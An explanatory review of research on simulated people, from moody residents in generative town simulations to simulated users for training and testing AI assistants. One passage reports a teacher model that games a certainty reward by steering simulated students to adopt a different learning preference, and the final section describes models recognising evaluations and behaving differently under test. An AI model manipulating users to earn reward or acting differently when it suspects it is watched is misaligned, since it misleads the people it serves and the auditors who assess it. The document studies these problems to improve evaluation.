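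Li and colleagues propose giving each resident an explicit map of beliefs and their causes. A tenant's map might link compulsory insurance to higher rents and higher rents to having to move. If somebody proposed a rent cap, the software could update the tenant's opinion by following the links, and a researcher could see why it had changed. They argue that this would also make residents more predictable across situations, but they haven't shown that it preserves disagreement in a town.

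### Residents with lasting moods

In the original Smallville software, residents had no lasting emotional state. If Bob insulted Alice in the morning, she might greet him warmly at lunch. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this emotional amnesia. In *Sentipolis*, they built a town of 25 residents whose moods carry over from one meeting to the next.

Each mood consists of three numbers between −1 and 1, for how pleasant the resident feels, how energised and how much in control. The numbers change after each turn of a conversation and again when the resident reflects on what has happened. Between events, they decay towards 0 according to

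s(t) = s(0) × 2^(−t/T),

where t is the time that has passed and T is the half-life, set at two hours. Suppose Marta quarrels with her flour supplier at eight in the morning, and her pleasure falls to −0.8. Without further upsets, it will be −0.4 at ten and −0.2 at noon. By eight in the evening, it will be about −0.01, so she'll have practically recovered. But the software also stores the quarrel together with her mood at the time. If the supplier comes back, it can retrieve both, and Marta can be cold to him again.

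The software compares the three numbers with real people's emotion ratings, picks the nearest emotion, such as annoyance, and has a model write a short description of how the resident feels. This description goes into the language model's prompt in place of the numbers.

To test the system, the researchers simulated twelve hours in steps of 20 minutes and compared the result with the original Smallville software. Three LLM judges scored the conversations. The table gives the lowest and highest change that any of them found:

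| Quality | GPT-4o mini | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional continuity | +68 to +189% | −6 to +30% | +110 to +316% |
| Empathy | +18 to +26% | −8 to −4% | +22 to +34% |
| Communication | +4 to +25% | +12 to +48% | +22 to +70% |
| Believability | −26 to −7% | +25 to +61% | +35 to +85% |

GPT-4o mini's residents remembered their feelings better but became less believable. Fu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model treats the description of a mood as an instruction to display it, so a mildly annoyed resident acts furious. Zhu and colleagues found similar overacting when they told simulated customers to be distraught. Grok's residents became slightly less empathetic, perhaps because they paid more attention to their own mood than to the other person's.

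The researchers also removed parts of the system one at a time, using another model, Kimi K2. Without the link between mood and memory, continuity fell by 1.72 points on a 10-point scale. Without decay, believability fell by 1.22. Replacing the written description of the mood with the raw numbers lowered continuity by 1.94 but raised believability by 0.67, which again suggests that describing an emotion in words can lead the model to overdo it. (These figures follow the text of the study. The heading of its results table defines the differences the other way round.)

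Residents with moods broke social rules slightly more often. Fu and colleagues see this as a gain in realism, since upset people are sometimes rude. They may be right, but they have no human figures to compare the rate with. And if they would also have counted fewer violations as an improvement, in manners, then no score could count against the system.

Fu and colleagues checked the judges more carefully, by having trained linguists score a sample of the conversations. The linguists' ratings agreed closely with one another and with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the judges. Agreement among the linguists was strongest for continuity (0.871 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and weakest for empathy (0.575). This is good evidence that the judge applied the scoring instructions much as a person would, but nobody compared the residents' moods with people's, so it doesn't show that they rise and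 fall in the same way. Fu and colleagues state that their results aren't validated against real populations and shouldn't inform real decisions without further testing.

The same limit applies to their measurements of the whole town. Friendships were mostly mutual, and residents formed loose groups that changed little over the day. But the researchers counted two residents as connected from their first conversation until the end, which by itself makes the groups look stable.

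### What a realistic town would prove

Larooij and Törnberg argue that generative simulations have inherited the problems of an older method, agent-based modelling, in which software simulates many individuals who follow simple rules to see what they do together. A famous example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation from the early 1970s. Its residents move house if too few of their neighbours are like them, and the town divides into separate districts.

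The model shows that such preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that they caused it in any real town, because discrimination by banks and governments can produce the same pattern. Similarly, when a simulated network forms groups or spreads rumours much as real ones do, this is weak evidence that its residents behave like people, since a quite different mechanism may be responsible.

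Critics of agent-based models also complained that researchers often invented the rules, that results were hard to reproduce, and that a model with enough adjustable parts could fit nearly any data. Language models seemed likely to fix the most obvious weakness, that the residents were too simple. But Larooij and Törnberg believe that using language models makes simulations harder to test. Nobody can read a rule out of billions of parameters, and the same starting point can lead to different results. This matters for Smallville because its figures for the party and the election come from a single run. If one resident had missed one conversation, half the guests might never have heard of the party.

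A language model's training data may also include the outcome being simulated. In one study in the review, simulated countries declared war and formed alliances, and the researchers checked these against history. A model trained on accounts of the real wars could simply reproduce the alliances, just as some digital twins seem to have reproduced a famous experiment on organ donation. Larooij and Törnberg raise this as a general danger. To rule it out, researchers would have to simulate events that happened after the model was trained or that don't appear in its training data.

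This criticism has reasonable answers. Larooij and Törnberg accept that a simulation only needs to be accurate enough for its purpose, and that complete realism is neither possible nor desirable. Park and colleagues designed Smallville to be believable for uses such as games and rehearsing difficult conversations, where it doesn't matter much whether 13 or 20 residents hear about a party. A designer who wants to know what could go wrong in a new online forum may also learn from a simulation that gets the frequencies wrong, as long as it produces problems she hadn't thought of.

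Another defence is that people are inconsistent too, and often make up reasons for their opinions afterwards. Li and colleagues reply that human contradictions usually have causes. Marta may want lower taxes and a better road to her bakery because she resents the taxes and needs the road. A simulated resident may hold both views only because the question was worded differently each time. Observers who read only one conversation with each would find Marta and the simulated resident equally human.

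These defences don't help a researcher who wants to predict what a population will do. Larooij and Törnberg's demand for comparison with real behaviour seems right for that purpose, and the test of the herd effect on the copy of Reddit shows that researchers can meet it. In that OASIS experiment, researchers changed one thing, an early like or dislike, and could compare how large an effect it had on simulated people and on real ones. A simulated town of bakers and customers would need a similar test. For example, a researcher could plant a rumour among simulated and real people and compare how many repeat it, how many question it and how much it has changed by the time it reaches the last person.

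## Effects on AI systems trained and tested with simulated people

Developers increasingly train AI assistants in conversations with simulated people, because conversations with real users are slow and expensive to collect. This provides another test of how authentic the simulated people are. If they are authentic, an assistant that improves by practising on them should also do better with real people. The test is hard to pass, since reinforcement learning also strengthens approaches that work only because the simulated people react unlike real ones.

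### A student who was easily persuaded

In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to adapt its teaching to the student. Each simulated student preferred either stories or hands-on activities, and the model had to find out which. One part of the model's reward scored the lesson's general quality without considering the student's preference. The other part came from a classifier that used the conversation so far to estimate the probability of each preference after every turn.

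The researchers tried several ways of turning this estimate into a reward. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the student's true preference, one version rewards accuracy, p − 1/2. Another rewards only certainty:

ln 2 + p × ln p + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p).

Suppose a student likes stories. If the classifier gives this a 95 percent probability, the accuracy reward is 0.45 and the certainty reward is 0.49. If it instead gives a 95 percent probability to the student liking hands-on activities, the accuracy reward is −0.45, but the certainty reward is still 0.49. The teacher can therefore earn the certainty reward by getting the student to sound like the other type.

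In a published conversation, a student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and suggests experiments. The student answers, "I learn best when I can actually do things", and eventually calls it the best class ever.

Gemini 1.5 Pro compared these lessons with those of a teacher trained without the classifier. It rated the teacher trained for certainty as better adapted to students who liked hands-on activities in 96 percent of comparisons, but to students who liked stories in only 0.5 percent. The average of 48 percent would by itself suggest that the training had changed nothing. Gemini also rated the same teacher's lessons higher in general quality in 65 percent of comparisons, perhaps because the students seemed so pleased.

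Wan and colleagues mainly blame the reward, especially the part that did not depend on the student's preference. Abdulhai and colleagues, two of whom worked on both studies, later blamed the student for being so easy to convince. Both explanations are plausible. With the accuracy rewards, changing the student's preference no longer increased the teacher's reward, and the teachers adapted better than the one trained without the classifier in 63 to 75 percent of comparisons. But an accuracy reward requires knowing the student's true preference, which a developer knows for a simulated student but usually not for a real one. Under either reward, the teacher's attempt to change the student's preference would have failed if the student had replied, "I'd still rather have a story."

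The student model came from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), in which a language model wrote both sides of each lesson from a single prompt. Such a model can make the student give in whenever that helps the lesson run smoothly. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) takes its lesson openings from the same collection but keeps each student's preference fixed, except in a separate test of switching. Fixing the preference prevents sudden conversions, but it also rules out a student who tries an experiment and finds that she likes it. The paper also makes the students frustrated, rude, anxious or disengaged. Before settling on a prompt, the researchers checked in 50 conversations whether these reactions fitted the preference.

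### Three assistants and 283 people

None of these teachers taught a real pupil. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, May 2026) reported an experiment whose final stage involved real people. The researchers trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5 3B, changing only the simulated user each copy practised with. In each conversation, the simulated user knew the goal, such as making a text more concise, and the assistant had to work it out. After at most five user messages, two LLM judges that also knew the goal scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and the average of their scores was the reward for GRPO training.

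The simplest simulated user was Qwen2.5 14B, prompted to play a person with that goal. Another was the same model after supervised fine-tuning on the user messages in WildChat.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants chose a topic from a list. In each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two of three assistants side by side, picked the better one and continued from there. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

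| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-player against starting assistant | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user against starting assistant | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user against trained with role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-player raised the assistant's reward considerably but made no detectable difference to real people. Participants often described that assistant's replies as stiff and full of bullet points. They found the replies of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user more personal and natural, but sometimes too long or too literary.

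A likely reason is that the user's replies determine which situations the assistant practises. A model role-playing the user tends to answer clearly and cooperate, so the assistant rarely deals with a vague complaint or a request that changes halfway through. Real users then lead it into conversations it has never had, much as a model trained by imitation is led by its own mistakes into situations its training data didn't cover.

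### What personas and larger models added

Only the simplest role-player took part in the human study. The researchers compared the others on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real chats. Each task has a checklist averaging 11.4 items, and three LLM judges decided by majority vote which items a reply met. An assistant wins a comparison if its reply meets more checklist items.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against starting assistant | Checklist items met |
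|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 51.1% |
| Role-player with a goal, 14B | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Role-player after a real opening message, 14B | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Role-player with a persona, 14B | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Role-player with a persona, newer 32B model | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Fine-tuned user, 7B | 67.9% | 60.7% |
| Fine-tuned user, 14B | 68.4% | 61.5% |
| Fine-tuned user, 32B | 75.0% | 64.8% |

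The personas were short instructions, such as to be impatient and expect quick answers. They improved on the simplest role-player, but no more than giving the role-player a real person's first message did. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0 percent of direct comparisons with the one trained with real first messages, which is within the margin of error of an even split.

Using a larger model for the role-player did not significantly improve the assistant either. However, the largest fine-tuned user model produced a clearly better assistant than the smaller ones did. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-player writes more fluently but no more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more of how people write.

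WildBench probably exaggerates the lead of the fine-tuned users because its tasks come from the same collection of chats as their training data, although the two share no conversations. With real people and other topics, the win rate against the starting assistant was 58 percent, compared with 68 percent on WildBench. The advantage was largest in creative writing and not significant in maths and programming, where the correctness of a reply doesn't depend on who asked.

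The result is also in some tension with the User-Sim Index, which ranked the best prompted simulators above the fine-tuned ones. The simulated customers in the Index had to follow detailed instructions about orders and bookings, a skill that chat logs don't teach, so developers evidently can't use its ranking to predict which simulator will train the best writing assistant.

### Trying a different simulated user

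A study with hundreds of people is expensive, so Suh and colleagues also tried a cheaper check, in which each assistant talked to simulated users it hadn't trained with. The scores come from the judges used in training, converted to a scale from 0 to 100:

| Simulated user in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with simplest role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned user |
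|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned user, trained on other chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player gained 20 points when tested with that role-player but only 12 with either fine-tuned user. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned user gained about 20 points or more with all four simulated users. With each role-player, it also did slightly better than the assistant trained with that role-player.

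The check ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, but it overstated the improvement, showing a gain of 12 points where the participants had noticed none. The tasks were different, and the judges were the ones the assistant had been trained to satisfy. So a poor result with an unfamiliar simulated user is a useful warning, but a good result doesn't show that people will be satisfied.

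### Teaching a simulated user to be difficult

A simulator can also learn specific kinds of difficult behaviour. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, describe a simulator from Meta that they trained in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5 in a 4B and a 9B version:

1. The model learned to predict the human's next message in 21.2 million examples from 62 collections of conversations.
2. It then learned from 2,155 conversations in which users had also reported why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. From these it learned to write a private thought before each message.
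3. Finally, reinforcement learning trained it on 23 simulation tasks and on customer-service conversations in which it had to show a particular kind of difficult behaviour.

GPT-5.6 sorted the difficult behaviour in the 2,155 conversations into 13 patterns. The most common was judging a reply by a standard the user had never mentioned. Others included adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, ignoring a clarifying question, and blaming the assistant for not guessing information the user had left out.

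The reward for this behaviour is

(2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5,

where e measures whether the pattern appears, p whether it comes at a suitable moment, n how natural it is and c whether it fits the facts of the case. If the model announces the behaviour instead of showing it, the reward is halved. This was necessary because in 41 percent of the 9B model's first attempts, it wrote lines such as "as a frustrated customer, I will now...". The habit largely disappeared within 50 training steps.

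This stage wasn't designed to match how often people are difficult. GPT-5.6 found 862 instances of difficult behavior in the 2,155 conversations, so at most 40 percent of them contained any, while two thirds of the customer-service training conversations called for it. The model did learn to stay cooperative when no pattern was assigned. It scored 80.2 on a five-part version of the User-Sim Index with this stage and 73.9 without it. On this version, MIMESIS 9B reacted to errors almost as people do (92.5, against 93.5 for people compared with each other), but its communication style was still very different (51.8 against 87.4).

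Phan and colleagues also report that an agent based on GPT-5.5 completed 63.6 percent of the τ-bench tasks with real customers and 82 to 84 percent with customers played by three leading models. With customers played by MIMESIS, its success rate was much closer to the rate with real customers. But Zhou and colleagues measured the same 63.6 percent with real customers and an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues took their figure from that study, some of the gap is due to the better agent, and a simulated customer with whom the GPT-5.5 agent completes only 63.6 percent of tasks is harder to serve than a real one.

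To test MIMESIS as a training partner, the researchers trained a Qwen3 8B agent in five environments, including travel planning, persuasion and τ-bench. They then tested it in these and three new environments, where nine models that it hadn't trained with played the user. The agent's average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user and 29.5 after training with MIMESIS. Training with MIMESIS led to higher scores with all nine users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points. One of the nine was GPT-5.6, with which the agent trained on GPT-5.5 might have been expected to do better.

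Another method raised the average to 31.1 by using the simulated user's private thoughts. After a conversation, another model reads the user's thought and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. A copy of the agent that can see the note then rates each word of the original reply, and training reinforces a word more if the note makes it more probable. With the settings used, a word that becomes twice as probable gets a weight of 0.97, and one that becomes half as probable gets 0.03. But the thoughts are invented, so if MIMESIS misrepresents why people are dissatisfied, the agent will learn to meet needs they don't have.

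All nine users in the test are language models. Five are general-purpose and four are simulators, including HumanLM and a model trained with DITTO. The results therefore show that the agent can cope with unfamiliar simulators, but this kind of evidence was too favorable in the experiment with writing assistants. Even success with people wouldn't prove that MIMESIS is realistic, because practice with unusually difficult customers may prepare an agent well for ordinary ones.

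### When the tested model can recognise the test

Developers also use simulated users to test whether a model will deceive people or help them do harm. If a simulated user is unrealistic, the model may recognize that it is being tested.

A simulated employee who wants help hiding a safety report might give her job, the company's name, the report's contents and her motive in a faultless first message, then never mention anything else. A real employee might paste in half an email and write "can u make this sound less bad". A model that recognises the simulated conversation as a test may refuse, even though it would have helped the real employee, and the auditor will think it safer than it is. It may instead treat the conversation as fiction and comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, making it look more dangerous than it is.

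Simulated conversations contain clues that a model can detect. Phan and colleagues had an LLM judge try to tell real conversations from simulated ones. Its accuracy differed from the 50 percent expected from guessing by 48.7 points when GPT-5.5 played the user and by 38.7 points when MIMESIS did, which presumably means it was right about 99 and 89 percent of the time. Copying people's writing style wasn't enough to prevent detection. Claude Opus 5 received a higher rating for style than MIMESIS (3.92 against 3.70 out of 5), but the judge recognised its conversations more easily.

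However, the judge was told to look for the difference, and a model under test is not. To find out whether the clues affect the model's behaviour, an auditor could make the same requests in a simulated user's words and in a real person's, and compare how often the model agrees to help. If the rates differ, a reward for passing as human, like the one used in Turing-RL, could make the simulated user less conspicuous, but it wouldn't ensure that the simulated user asks for what real employees ask for or gives up when they would.
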